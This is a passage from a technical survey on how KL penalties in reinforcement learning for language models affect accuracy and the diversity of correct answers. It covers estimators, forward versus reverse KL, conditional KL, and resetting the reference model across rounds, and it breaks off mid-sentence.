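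When the reward is 0 or 1, the optimal policy's odds of a correct answer are the reference's odds multiplied by $e^{1/\beta}$. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) uses this relationship to translate $\beta$ into a target accuracy. To aim for 90%, a developer needs a $\beta$ of 0.23 if the reference is right 10% of the time, and 0.45 if it is right half the time. The same $\beta$ therefore has different effects on different starting models, and on easy and hard prompts within one run. At $\beta = 0.1$ the multiplier is about 22,000, so if the reference is right 1% of the time on a prompt, the target accuracy is 99.6%. Smaller coefficients can hardly raise the target on such a prompt.

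As $\beta$ approaches zero, the target approaches what Dymetman calls the filtered model, which is the reference policy with the wrong answers removed and the correct ones scaled up by a common factor. If the reference is right with probability $A$, the filtered model's KL divergence from it is $-\log A$, or 0.22 in the prime-number example. Every other fully correct policy has a larger divergence. At exactly $\beta = 0$, the objective no longer favours the filtered model over other fully correct policies.

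### The penalty as a prior

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, read the formula for $\pi^*$ as Bayes' rule. The reference policy is the prior, $\exp(r(y)/\beta)$ is the evidence, and $\pi^*$ is the posterior, the prior updated on that evidence. Reward training with a KL penalty is then variational inference, a standard technique for fitting a model to a posterior that is hard to sample from directly.

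In this reading, the penalty prevents degeneration. Without it, the objective is expected reward alone, and if one response has the highest reward, the best policy gives that response a probability of 1. Better exploration would not help, because the problem lies in the objective. A perfect reward would not help either, because few people want a language model that can produce only one response, even if it really is the best. Korbak and colleagues cite reports of lost fluency and diversity from reward training in translation, summarisation, dialogue and code generation. They also cite a method that gets comparable results by minimising a divergence from a target distribution, without maximising reward. They conclude that matching a distribution, rather than maximising reward, accounts for the success of KL-penalised training.

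They separate two tasks that a developer can fail at independently: choosing a target distribution, and getting the model to match it. They concede that their account is little help in choosing settings such as $\beta$. It also doesn't explain why, in practice, reward rises roughly with the square root of the KL divergence.

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) makes a stronger claim, that a penalised policy cannot collapse. It proves that the optimum gives a nonzero probability to every response that the reference can produce. The proof is sound, but a nonzero probability can be far too small to matter. In the example with $\beta = 0.1$, a developer who drew a thousand samples would almost certainly never see the answer 15, though its probability is nonzero. Suppressing a wrong answer is welcome, but the same arithmetic also suppresses good answers with slightly lower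 scores, which removes diversity.

### How the target treats any two answers

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, examined whether the target distribution is itself diverse. Their main tool is the ratio between the probabilities of two answers. Both probabilities contain the same factor $1/Z$, which cancels, and taking logarithms gives

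$$\log \frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi^*(y_2)} = \log \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2)} + \frac{r(y_1) - r(y_2)}{\beta}$$

The ratio at the optimum thus depends only on the ratio in the reference, the gap in reward and $\beta$.

Suppose the reference gives two answers the same probability, but one scores 0.1 higher. With $\beta = 0.001$, a value that GX-Chen and colleagues describe as common, the higher-scoring answer is $e^{100}$, or about $10^{43}$, times as likely at the optimum. With $\beta = 0.1$, it is only 2.7 times as likely. Reward models rarely give two essays exactly the same score, so with a very small $\beta$ the optimal policy puts almost all its probability on one essay, which may score highest only because of error in the reward model. The two answers' relative likelihood depends only on the reward gap divided by $\beta$, so doubling every reward has the same effect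 as halving $\beta$.

When two answers are both correct under a verifiable reward, the last term of the equation is zero. Their probabilities therefore keep the ratio they had in the reference, whatever the value of $\beta$, as Gai and colleagues also found. If the reference gives one correct answer 15 times the probability of another, so does the target. Lowering $\beta$ makes wrong answers rarer but never raises a rare correct answer relative to a common one. GX-Chen and colleagues show that this also holds for a penalty based on forward KL.

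The result holds for solution modes as well as single responses, because the formula multiplies the probability of every correct response by the same factor. Each mode keeps its share of the correct answers, so the target has the same PCMD as the reference. For example, if the reference has two modes in a ratio of 15 to 1, both the reference and the target have 1.13 effective modes.

The claim in the paper's title therefore covers two situations. The target is much narrower than the reference when rewards are unequal and $\beta$ is small, but when rewards are equal, it is exactly as diverse among correct answers as the reference was. GX-Chen and colleagues count a distribution as multimodal only if every high-reward answer has a high probability, so a target that exactly copies an uneven reference doesn't count. "Collapse" is a misleading name for that outcome, because training towards such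 a target would lose none of the starting model's variety among correct answers.

An entropy bonus, which adds $\eta$ times the policy's entropy to the objective, changes the ratio between the probabilities of equally rewarded answers. It raises the reference ratio to the power $\beta/(\beta + \eta)$, so with $\eta = \beta$, a ratio of 15 to 1 becomes 3.9 to 1. But the bonus also flattens the distribution over wrong responses, and used alone it leaves the policy as sensitive to small reward gaps as a KL penalty does.

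When answers differ in both reward and reference probability, $\beta$ decides which one the target favours. Setting the log-ratio to zero gives the coefficient at which the preference flips:

$$\beta_{\text{flip}} = \frac{r(y_2) - r(y_1)}{\log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2)}$$

In an example from GX-Chen and colleagues, one answer has a reward of 0.75 and a reference log-probability of −4.05, and a rarer answer has a reward of 1.0 and a log-probability of −5.95. The two become equally likely at $\beta$ = 0.25/1.90, or about 0.132. At $\beta = 0.15$ the common answer is 1.3 times as likely as the rare one. At 0.10 the rare one is 1.8 times as likely as the common one, and at 0.01 it is about ten billion times as likely. Only a narrow range of coefficients gives both answers a substantial probability. With three or more answers, each pair balances at a different $\beta$,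 so usually no single value balances them all. The paper proposes a reward correction called MARA, which adjusts the rewards of good answers until they balance.

### Estimating the penalty from samples

Nobody can compute the KL divergence over whole responses exactly, because there are too many possible responses. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are over a billion responses of just two tokens. Developers estimate the divergence from the responses they have already sampled. For each token, let $\rho$ be its probability under the reference divided by its probability under the policy. Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, compare the two most common estimators:

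$$K_1 = -\log \rho, \qquad K_3 = \rho - 1 - \log \rho$$

The estimate for a response is the sum of the estimates for its tokens. In the earlier example, the policy answers 11 with a probability of 0.6 and each other number with a probability of 0.1. If each number is one token, a sampled 11 has $\rho = 1/3$, so $K_1$ is 1.10 and $K_3$ is 0.43. Any other answer has $\rho = 2$, so $K_1$ is −0.69 and $K_3$ is 0.31. When these values are weighted by 0.6 and 0.4, both estimators average 0.38, the true KL divergence. Many developers prefer $K_3$ because it is never negative and varies less from sample to sample.

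Even an accurate estimate of the divergence can give an inaccurate gradient, depending on where the estimate enters the calculation. A developer can subtract it from the reward as a plain number, as was usual in early RLHF, which lowers the reward for a response that is much more probable than it was under the reference model. The developer can instead add the estimate to the loss and differentiate it directly, as in GRPO.

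With $K_1$ in the loss, the penalty adds noise but does not systematically pull the policy towards the reference. The reference probability is a constant, so it drops out of the derivative, and what remains averages to zero. With $K_3$ in the loss, the average gradient is that of forward KL at each token, so training optimises a different objective from the stated one. With $K_3$ in the reward, the gradient is that of reverse KL minus that of forward KL, so part of the penalty pushes the policy away from the reference.

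| Estimator | Placement | Average gradient | Training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| $K_1$ | Reward | Reverse KL, as intended | Stable |
| $K_1$ | Loss | Zero | Often unstable |
| $K_3$ | Reward | Reverse KL minus forward KL | Partial or complete collapse |
| $K_3$ | Loss | Forward KL at each token | Stable |

The last column comes from experiments in which Shah and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on competition mathematics, with coefficients from 0.05 to 1. "Collapse" here refers to accuracy, not diversity. Of the two stable versions, $K_1$ in the reward gave better results. At $\beta = 0.05$, the Qwen model trained this way had higher accuracy than the one trained with $K_3$ in the loss, by a relative average of 6% on mathematics and 19% on science questions outside the training domain. Adding either estimator to both the reward and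 the loss also gives the correct gradient.

These results make $K_1$ in the reward a sensible default for accuracy, but they do not show that it preserves more diversity. In Qwen checkpoints, entropy was lower with $K_1$ in the reward than with $K_3$ in the loss. Shah and colleagues did not find that the lower entropy explained the difference in accuracy, and entropy alone does not measure how many kinds of solution remained.

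The correct gradient also requires responses from the current policy. Large training systems often update the policy while an older copy is still generating responses, and then none of the four versions is exact. In *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) study the weighting each kind of KL penalty needs in that setting. Even an inexact penalty can help. In runs with long delays between sampling and updating, Shah and colleagues found that both stable versions prevented breakdowns that occurred without a penalty.

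GRPO divides the reward term by $\sigma_R$, the standard deviation of a group's rewards, but does not divide a KL term in the loss. Relative to the reward, the penalty's effective coefficient is therefore roughly $\beta\sigma_R$. Since $\sigma_R$ is 0.5 when half the responses to a prompt are correct and 0.24 when 15 of 16 are correct, the penalty has about half as much weight on the easier prompt.

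The penalty also requires extra memory and computation, because the reference is a second copy of the model. At two bytes per parameter, a 7-billion-parameter reference takes up 14 gigabytes. It needs no gradients or optimiser state, so it takes far less memory than the policy in training. Each sampled response requires a forward pass through the reference to obtain its token probabilities. A backward pass takes about twice as much computation as a forward pass, so the reference pass adds roughly a third to the computation for one update on that response. Generating the response is usually slower still, because the model has to produce tokens one at a time. Some developers omit the penalty, partly to save memory and partly to let the policy explore more freely.

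### When training misses its target

GX-Chen and colleagues tested ordinary KL-penalised training by asking Qwen2.5-3B to choose 1 or 2 uniformly at random and write the answer in a fixed format. Either number earned a reward of 1, and anything else earned 0. They used KL coefficients from 0.001 to 0.03 and several random seeds. Most runs earned nearly the full reward, but all except one ended up giving a single answer. In most cases that answer was 1, which the starting model already favoured.

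This is a greater loss of diversity than the formula for the optimum predicts. Both numbers earn the same reward, so the target keeps the starting model's ratio at every $\beta$. If the starting model chose 1 in 70% of its valid answers, the target would too. The runs that settled on 2 are even harder to reconcile with the formula, because the target never gives the rarer of two equally rewarded answers the higher probability. But in a simulation with 100 possible answers and no language model, the trained policy preserved a ratio of 15 to 1. The collapse in the language model must therefore come largely from the path training took.

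For example, suppose a prompt has two correct answers and one wrong one, each with a probability of one third under the reference. Chance has moved the policy to 0.4 and 0.2 for the correct answers and 0.4 for the wrong one. In the noise-free equation from Sinha and colleagues, the reward increases the log-ratio between the two correct answers at a rate of 0.08, while an added KL penalty with $\beta = 0.01$ reduces it at a rate of 0.0017. So while the policy is still learning to avoid the wrong answer, the reward pushes it towards the leading correct answer almost 50 times as strongly as the penalty pulls it back.

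Once the policy stops making mistakes, the reward no longer favours either answer and only the penalty remains. For two correct answers with equal reference probabilities, it changes the log-ratio at a rate of

$$\frac{d}{dt}\log \frac{p_1}{p_2} = -2\beta\, p_1 p_2 \log \frac{p_1}{p_2}$$

With $\beta = 0.01$, the log-ratio falls at a rate of 0.0044 when the split is 80 to 20, but at only 0.00014 when it is 99.9 to 0.1. Without noise, the penalty would eventually restore the balance, but recovery is slowest when the policy has narrowed the most. With finite samples, recovery may never start. If $K_1$ is in the reward and all the responses in a group are identical, they all have the same penalty, so subtracting the group average leaves every advantage at zero.

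For equally rewarded answers, $\beta$ therefore affects how strongly training pulls the policy towards the target ratio, but not the ratio itself. In the prime-number example, always answering 11 instead of using all four primes equally lowers the objective by 0.14 at $\beta = 0.1$ but only by 0.0014 at $\beta = 0.001$, a difference that noise in the updates can easily outweigh.

A model may also be unable to represent its target. Dymetman showed this with a tiny model that generates three tokens from a vocabulary of 0, 1 and 2. A sequence is correct if its first and last tokens match, so 9 of the 27 possible sequences are correct. The trained model's last token depended only on the middle one, so the model could not reproduce the filtered reference. With $\beta = 0.5$, it spread its probability over about 19 sequences. With $\beta = 0.2$, it gave 97% to three sequences: 000, 111 and 222.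 With $\beta = 0.1$, it gave 97% to 000 alone. The experiment used exact gradients, so sampling noise did not cause this.

The model's limited form, which Dymetman considers the main cause of the collapse, explains only part of it. A model that chooses its last token based on the middle one can produce at most three different sequences if it is always correct, which accounts for the drop from nine to three. But it could still have produced 000, 111 and 222 with full accuracy, and that policy would have scored higher on the penalised objective than one that writes only 000, because it is closer to the reference. The drop from three sequences to one therefore results from the optimisation path. Consistent with this, a version of the model that could represent the filtered reference also collapsed at small $\beta$, which Dymetman attributes to the steep gains in accuracy available early in training.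 The model's form is an unlikely explanation in the 1-or-2 task, because a 3-billion-parameter language model can represent any split between two numbers.

The round-zero measurements help a developer tell whether the target is unsuitable or training has missed it. If all correct answers earn the same reward and PCMD after training matches that of the reference, the policy has kept as much variety as the target has. If that is too little variety, changing $\beta$ will not help, and the developer needs a more varied reference or a different reward. If PCMD has fallen on the same prompts, training has missed its target, and a stronger penalty may help. The KL divergence over whole responses provides a second check. For a prompt that the reference answers correctly with probability $A$, the divergence at the target is at most $-\log A$. In the prime-number example that limit is 0.22, while a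 policy that always answers 11 has a divergence of 1.61.

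## How much diversity a KL penalty keeps within one training run

The optimum under a KL penalty keeps the reference model's mix of correct answers, but training often misses that optimum, so developers have to learn from experiments how much diversity a given β preserves. In the most direct test, from ModeBench, d'Aliberti and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a half-billion-parameter model, with six values of β from 0.001 to 0.3. The starting model was the reference, and every run made 3,072 updates, each on 16 new samples. At β = 0.3, the results differed sharply between the meal-planning domain, PantryPlan, and the algebra domain, MathIR.

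| Domain | Training | Pass@8 | PCMD |
|---|---|---|---|
| PantryPlan | No penalty | 0.53 | 0.000 |
| PantryPlan | β = 0.3 | 0.825 | 0.931 |
| PantryPlan | Replay | 0.797 | 0.557 |
| MathIR | No penalty | 0.46 | 0.000 |
| MathIR | β = 0.3 | 0.207 | 0.099 |
| MathIR | Replay | 0.816 | 0.039 |

The pass@8 figures without a penalty come from only two random seeds. An alternative to the penalty is replay, in which the trainer stores one correct answer for each mode it has found and keeps training on all of them equally.

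Averaged over the three domains where the starting model's PCMD could be estimated, a larger KL coefficient β preserved more diversity but lowered pass@8. In PantryPlan, training without a penalty reduced PCMD from 0.91 to zero, while the strongest penalty preserved all of it. With the strongest penalty in MathIR, correct answers covered 1.11 effective modes instead of one, but pass@8 was less than half its value after training without a penalty. In graph colouring, no coefficient matched replay's combination of accuracy and diversity.

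The PantryPlan result is less impressive than it looks, because high pass@8 and PCMD scores take little skill on this task. Each answer is six binary digits, one per ingredient, and an average problem has about 18 valid combinations out of 64. On such a problem, a model that wrote random digits would be right 28% of the time, with a pass@8 of 0.93 and a PCMD of 0.94. The model trained without a penalty nearly always repeated itself, so its pass@8 of 0.53 means a single answer was right about half the time. The penalised model could have reached its pass@8 of 0.825 with only 20% accuracy per attempt, if all problems were equally hard. Someone who wants one meal plan might therefore well prefer the model trained without a penalty.

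### Strong and weak references

Wang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning*, offer an explanation for such contrasts. They treat planning as finding a path through a graph, where the model chooses one node after another and earns a reward of 1 if the whole path is valid. Suppose the starting model chooses next node $k$ with probability $q_{\text{base}}(k)$, and $p(k)$ is the chance that this step belongs to a valid path. With a KL penalty, training settles where each node has either zero probability or

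$$q(k) \propto q_{\text{base}}(k)\, \exp\left(\frac{p(k)}{\beta}\right)$$

A valid step that the starting model rarely took therefore keeps some probability, but the penalty also prevents it from becoming common. This preserves useful alternatives if the starting model is capable, but it preserves mistakes if the model is weak. The formula also allows a valid step to have zero probability, so a policy can settle with some paths missing, and the penalty will not restore them.

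Wang and colleagues tested this on a one-layer transformer and a random graph of 100 nodes. They measured diversity by counting the different correct paths in 100 samples for each pair of start and destination nodes. Without a KL penalty, the model reached 100% training accuracy but ended with one path per pair, and its accuracy on new pairs fell as training continued. With a penalty, it kept many paths but made more mistakes, and a larger coefficient increased both diversity and mistakes.

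The model is tiny, but the formula for the optimum gives the same trade-off when the reward is 0 or 1. The table shows the target accuracy for four starting accuracies.

| Reference accuracy | β = 0.1 | β = 0.2 | β = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 96% | 13% | 2.7% |
| 1% | 99.6% | 60% | 22% |
| 10% | over 99.9% | 94% | 76% |
| 50% | over 99.9% | 99% | 97% |

At β = 0.3, training can reach high accuracy if the reference model is right half the time, but the target accuracy is only 2.7% if the reference is right once in a thousand attempts. That target would give a pass@8 of about 0.20, close to the 0.207 in MathIR, though the match is only suggestive because it rests on an assumed starting accuracy. When β is 0.04 or less, the target accuracy is almost 100% in every row, so any benefit to diversity has to come from the path that training takes.

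A developer can use the table to rule out coefficients. For example, if many training prompts have a starting accuracy near 1%, a β of 0.3 will prevent most of the learning on them. The exact values apply only when a correct answer earns one point more than a wrong one and the penalty has its intended gradient, so a coefficient from one recipe may be far too strong or too weak in another.

Earlier experiments with reward models also gave mixed results. In *SuperHF* (Mukobi, Chatain and colleagues, 2023), a KL penalty kept completions about as varied as those of the base model, but Kirk and colleagues found a large loss of diversity among completions for the same prompt despite a coefficient of 0.05. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) found that the penalty raised the proxy reward at a given distance from the starting model but not the gold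 reward, so its effect on quality resembled that of stopping training early. They did not study diversity, but their result suggests comparing the accuracy and diversity of a penalised run with those of an earlier checkpoint from an unpenalised run, to check whether the penalty does more than slow training down.

### Small coefficients and schedules

Even a very small penalty may slow the early narrowing. In *RETOOLSQL*, Kakkar, Dhir and colleagues (2026) trained models to answer questions by writing database queries, running them and fixing errors. On Gemma 4 E4B, a small model, they compared training without a penalty to training with β at 0.005 for the first 40 steps, 0.001 for the next 40 and zero afterwards.

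Without the penalty, token entropy fell from about 0.40 to 0.10 within 40 steps, and accuracy stopped improving. With the schedule, entropy fell more slowly, to about 0.20, and the model was still improving after step 100. Under greedy decoding, where the model always picks the most likely token, its final accuracy was 2.09 percentage points higher than without the penalty.

The target distribution cannot explain this difference. The reward gave 2 points for a query with the right result, so at β = 0.005 the formula multiplies the odds of a correct query by at least $e^{400}$. The optimum is practically the same as the reference with all wrong answers removed. If the schedule caused the improvement, it must have done so by changing the path of training. This could plausibly have happened in the early steps, because the reward pushes hardest towards the leading correct answer while the policy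 still makes many mistakes.

Part of a fall in entropy can come simply from greater accuracy. Huang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms*, split a policy's entropy over whole responses into three parts:

$$H(\pi) = h(\rho) + \rho\, H(\pi^{+}) + (1-\rho)\, H(\pi^{-})$$

Here $\rho$ is accuracy, $h(\rho)$ is the entropy of being right or wrong (at most 0.69), and $\pi^{+}$ and $\pi^{-}$ are the policy's distributions over correct and incorrect responses. In the experiments, incorrect responses usually had several times the entropy of correct ones. Suppose incorrect responses have an entropy of 30 and correct ones 10. If accuracy rises from 30% to 80%, total entropy falls from about 24.6 to 14.5, even though the correct responses are as varied as before.

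In the database experiment, however, the run with the schedule ended with higher accuracy and higher entropy, so greater accuracy is unlikely to account for the gap. The more serious weakness is that Kakkar and colleagues did not compare how many different queries the two runs produced. The experiment is also a single comparison on one small model. Their 31-billion-parameter model started with an entropy of only 0.17, which fell to between 0.02 and 0.08 during training. Despite the low entropy, its pass@16, the share of questions it solved within 16 attempts, hardly changed, going from 76.9% to 77.2%.

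A decaying schedule suits a developer who wants some protection early on without limiting later gains. But once β reaches zero, the penalty no longer pulls the policy back towards the reference. Kakkar and colleagues trained for a single pass over 6,601 questions, so their results do not show how long the benefit lasts after the penalty ends.

### Whether the direction of the divergence matters

Some researchers blame the loss of diversity on the direction of the KL divergence. An answer that the policy has stopped producing adds almost nothing to reverse KL (usually called "mode-seeking"), but forward KL ("mass-covering") becomes very large if the policy drops an answer that the reference often gives.

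Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The Choice of Divergence*, tested alternatives to reverse KL, including Jensen–Shannon divergence, which averages the KL divergences of the two policies from an equal mixture of both. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on database questions from the BIRD benchmark and tested it on both BIRD and Spider, which uses different databases.

| Training | BIRD, greedy accuracy | BIRD, pass@16 | Spider, pass@16 |
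|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 42.4 | 75.0 | 93.2 |
| GRPO without a penalty | 58.5 | 67.7 | 80.6 |
| Reverse KL | 60.0 | 71.8 | 80.6 |
| Forward KL | 60.4 | 71.6 | 85.7 |
| Jensen–Shannon, weight 0.01 | 59.8 | 68.1 | 80.8 |
| Jensen–Shannon, weight 0.2 | 62.8 | 72.4 | 84.1 |

The strongest evidence for forward KL is that it preserves skills outside the training task, rather than diversity within it. On BIRD, forward and reverse KL preserved pass@16 about equally well. Forward KL did better on Spider, and its advantage was larger still when Li and colleagues tested the database-trained models on mathematics problems. Averaged over six mathematics benchmarks, with 8 to 64 attempts per problem, the success rate was 61.0% with forward KL and 48.5% with reverse KL, compared with 60.4% for the starting model.

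The comparison also changed more than the direction of the KL divergence. Before training, Li and colleagues sampled eight answers to each prompt from the starting model. They trained on prompts with at least six correct answers using only the divergence term, and on the rest using only the reward. With forward KL, the divergence-only training amounts to further supervised training on the starting model's own correct answers, which the ordinary reverse-KL baseline did not include.

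The study also tested several divergences intermediate between reverse and forward KL, using the same division of prompts, which helps to separate these factors. Pass@16 on Spider rose from 80.1% to 82.5% and then 83.6% as the divergence moved closer to forward KL, which scored 85.7%. This is the study's best evidence for an effect of KL direction, although the same penalty weight may not constrain the model equally under different divergences.

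Jensen–Shannon divergence outperformed reverse KL only at larger weights. At a weight of 0.01, the same as for reverse KL, it was worse on BIRD and not meaningfully better on Spider. Applying both the reward and the Jensen–Shannon term to every prompt raised pass@16 on BIRD to 76.6%, above the starting model, but lowered greedy accuracy to 57.4%.

GX-Chen and colleagues (ICLR 2026) argue that whether a policy keeps several modes depends less on the direction of the KL penalty than on its strength, the gaps in reward and the reference probabilities. The mathematics supports them for the optimal policy, because equally rewarded answers keep their reference ratio under either direction.

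Direction does change how far the penalty limits accuracy. Huang and colleagues derive the best policy under a forward-KL penalty:

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\beta\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}{\lambda - r(y)}$$

where $\lambda$ is the number that makes the probabilities sum to one.

At β = 0.3, if the reference model is right 1% of the time, the target accuracy is 70% under forward KL and 22% under reverse KL. If it is right half the time, the target accuracy is 87% under forward KL and 97% under reverse KL. Forward KL therefore allows larger gains on hard prompts but keeps more wrong answers on easy ones. Li and colleagues avoided much of this problem by using only prompts that the model mostly solved and rehearsing only correct answers.

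Forward and reverse KL can also take different paths to the same mix of correct answers. In the earlier example of two correct answers whose split had drifted from 50/50 to 99.9/0.1, reverse KL with β = 0.01 reduced the log-ratio at a rate of only 0.00014. Forward KL changes each answer's logit in proportion to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y) - \pi(y)$, which gives a rate of 0.01, about 70 times as fast. This would explain how the direction of the KL can matter in training even if GX-Chen and colleagues are right about the optimum. However, the benefit depends on sampling from the reference. A handful of stored samples will usually miss an answer with a reference probability of 0.001, and then forward KL will not rehearse it.

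Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues found signs of both effects in *Whatever Remains Must Be True* (2025). They trained a 7-billion-parameter model to write proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Their method fits the policy directly to the filtered reference, which contains only correct answers, and a parameter α moves the fit from forward KL at 0 to reverse KL at 1. The model solved the most theorems within 256 attempts when α was near 0, but was more accurate on a single attempt when α was near 1.

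The paper attributes the loss of diversity to reverse KL, but its results show that a strong reverse-KL penalty also helps preserve diversity. GRPO without a penalty gained single-attempt accuracy but lost coverage, and on one theorem it wrote 16 identical proofs. With β = 0.1, it improved accuracy without much loss of coverage, and only three theorems that the starting model could solve became unsolvable within the sampling budget. Fitting with α = 0.25 still gave better coverage, so the strength of the penalty does not fully explain the differences in coverage.

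Kruszewski and colleagues suggest that the direction of the KL divergence could matter because it changes the path of training or because it changes which policy a limited model can best fit. To tell these apart, they propose starting near forward KL and gradually moving towards reverse KL. If the final model keeps more diversity than one trained near reverse KL throughout, the path matters. Otherwise, the final objective probably determines the result.

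A second experiment could separate the effect of the KL direction from the effect of rehearsal. Shah and colleagues showed that the $K_3$ estimator in GRPO's loss already has the average gradient of forward KL at each token, but it uses responses from the current policy. A developer could compare it with forward KL on stored responses from the reference model, using the same prompts and tuning both coefficients to reach the same accuracy. If only the stored responses preserved the number of solution modes, rehearsal would be the main cause. So far, the evidence favours forward or Jensen–Shannon rehearsal for retaining abilities outside the training task, but it does not show that changing the KL direction alone would prevent collapse.

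### Penalising drift only among correct answers

An ordinary KL penalty charges the policy for removing wrong answers as well as for narrowing the correct ones. Huang and colleagues propose a *conditional KL* penalty that removes the first charge. It compares $\pi^{+}$, the policy's distribution over correct responses, with the reference's distribution over correct responses:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi^{+} \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}^{+})$$

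In the prime-number example, a policy that drops 15 and gives each prime a probability of 0.25 has an ordinary KL divergence of 0.22 but a conditional divergence of zero. A policy that always answers 11 has a conditional divergence of 1.39. Penalising the conditional divergence therefore lets the model become more accurate but still discourages it from settling on one correct answer.

The penalty applies only to correct responses. Training computes the log-ratio of policy to reference probability for each correct response in a group, then subtracts the average over those responses from each log-ratio to estimate the penalty. Suppose a group has three correct responses, and one is four times as likely under the policy as under the reference while the other two are unchanged. Their log-ratios are 1.39, 0 and 0, with an average of 0.46. With β = 1, the first response's reward falls by 0.92 and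 the other two rewards each rise by 0.46. If all three responses had become four times as likely, the penalty would be zero for each.

Huang and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on competition mathematics with GRPO, using either an ordinary or a conditional KL penalty. Over 20 passes through the data, a conditional penalty with β = 1 preserved about as much entropy among correct responses as an ordinary penalty with β = 0.3, and gave consistently higher accuracy. It also gave better pass@k than an ordinary penalty of similar strength in tests that included much harder problems. We would expect these results if the ordinary penalty partly acts to preserve mistakes.

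Conditional KL still depends on which responses the policy samples. It needs at least two correct responses in a group, and if all the correct responses are identical, their log-ratios are too, so the penalty disappears. The gradient's average strength is proportional to the number of correct responses minus one, so with two correct responses out of 16, it is a fifteenth of what it would be if all 16 were correct. The penalty is therefore weakest on hard prompts, and it cannot recover a mode that the policy no longer samples. Updates to wrong responses can also shift the balance among correct ones through the model's shared parameters. The results so far come from one small model and measure the entropy of whole responses, which can change with wording alone.

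### Training without a penalty

Several recipes for reasoning models omit the KL penalty, including DAPO, a widely used variant of GRPO. Kruszewski and colleagues also set its coefficient β to zero by default because their reward was verifiable. With a reward model, the penalty helps keep responses within the range where the model's scores are reliable. A proof checker has no such range, so a policy can still receive accurate rewards after moving far from its starting point. Dropping the penalty also removes the need for a reference model and lets a weak starting model improve further. In experiments by Li and colleagues, reverse-KL coefficients above 0.02 prevented the model from outperforming DAPO.

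DAPO instead relies partly on asymmetric clipping. The usual rule removes the incentive to raise or lower a token's probability by more than 20% in one update. Kakkar and colleagues, who combined DAPO's rule with their decaying penalty, raised the limit on increases to 28%, so a token with a probability of 0.01 could rise to 0.0128 instead of 0.012. This lets rare but successful tokens become likely faster, but it doesn't help an answer that never appears in the samples. It can also make training less stable. When Li and colleagues trained Llama on mathematics, training crashed with the wider limit, so they had to return to the usual one.

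Removing the penalty is easier to justify for a model that will give one answer to familiar kinds of question than for one that has to search for a solution over many attempts. Llama trained with DAPO on BIRD gained 17.6 percentage points in greedy accuracy, but its pass@16 fell by 6 points on BIRD and 16.5 points on Spider. In the experiments on conditional KL, the model trained without a penalty was more accurate on problems similar to its training data but collapsed on the hardest benchmark.

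## Keeping, resetting or loosening the reference over many rounds

If the reference and the reward stay fixed, the optimal policy under a KL penalty is the same in every round, so it does not narrow further after the first round. Training can still lose diversity by missing that optimum. If the developer replaces the reference with the latest policy after each round, the optimal policy becomes narrower every time, wherever good answers differ in reward.

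### What resets do to the optimum

Let $\pi_0$ be the starting model, and suppose that every round reaches its optimum. With a reset after each round, the reference in round $i$ is the policy from round $i-1$, so the exponential factors accumulate:

$$\pi_i(y) \propto \pi_{i-1}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta} \propto \pi_{i-2}(y)\, e^{2r(y)/\beta} \propto \dots \propto \pi_0(y)\, \exp\left(\frac{r(y)}{\beta/i}\right)$$

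*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) shows that the last expression is the optimum of a single round with the coefficient $\beta/i$. With a fixed reference, the optimum in every round is $\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$, rescaled to sum to 1.

Suppose the starting model gives answer A a probability of 60% and answer B 40%. A earns a reward of 1.0, B earns 0.8, and $\beta$ is 0.2. Each time the formula is applied, the odds of A are multiplied by $e^{0.2/0.2}$, or about 2.72.

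| Completed rounds | Fixed reference (A/B) | Reset after every round (A/B) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60/40 | 60/40 |
| 1 | 80/20 | 80/20 |
| 2 | 80/20 | 92/8 |
| 3 | 80/20 | 97/3 |
| 5 | 80/20 | 99.6/0.4 |

After five rounds with a fixed reference, eight samples have an 83% chance of including B. With resets, the chance is under 4%.

Resets also make the usual training log misleading, because it tracks the policy's KL divergence from the current reference. In the fifth round, that divergence is only 0.003, but the divergence from the starting model is 0.48, compared with 0.09 under a fixed reference. A developer who resets the reference should therefore keep the starting model and log the divergence from it too.

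A larger coefficient can offset the effect of resetting the reference. Five rounds with resets and $\beta = 1.0$ end at 80/20, the same as a fixed reference with $\beta = 0.2$. Comparing resets with a fixed reference at the same $\beta$ therefore confounds the choice of reference with the total strength of the penalty.

When answers have equal rewards, the optimal policy keeps the original ratio of their probabilities, however many times the reference is reset. With a verifiable reward, resets should therefore remove wrong answers without changing the mix of correct ones.

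In practice, training drifts among correct answers, and resetting the reference tends to preserve that drift. Suppose two correct answers start at 50/50 and chance moves the policy to 80/20. A fixed reference pulls it back towards 50/50, though only slowly at small $\beta$. After a reset, the penalty pulls towards 80/20 instead, so it opposes any later chance movement back towards 50/50.

### Where training departs from the formula

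In iterated RLHF, the developer refits the reward model between rounds. With a fixed reference, the optimum depends only on the latest reward, whereas with resets the rewards from all rounds add up. Suppose the first reward model in the example scores A higher by 0.2 and the second scores B higher by 0.2. After two rounds, a fixed reference gives a 36/64 split in favour of B, while resets return the split to 60/40. A better reward model can therefore completely undo an earlier one's mistake if the reference is fixed. Resets average over the reward models, which helps if their errors differ but preserves a shared error.

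A fixed reference offers less protection when the policy influences its own reward. In the self-rewarding loop that Fu and colleagues analysed, the current policy supplies both the reward and the reference, and with $\beta = 1$ an answer rises from 0.6 to 0.96 in three rounds. If the reference stayed at the starting model, the update would become

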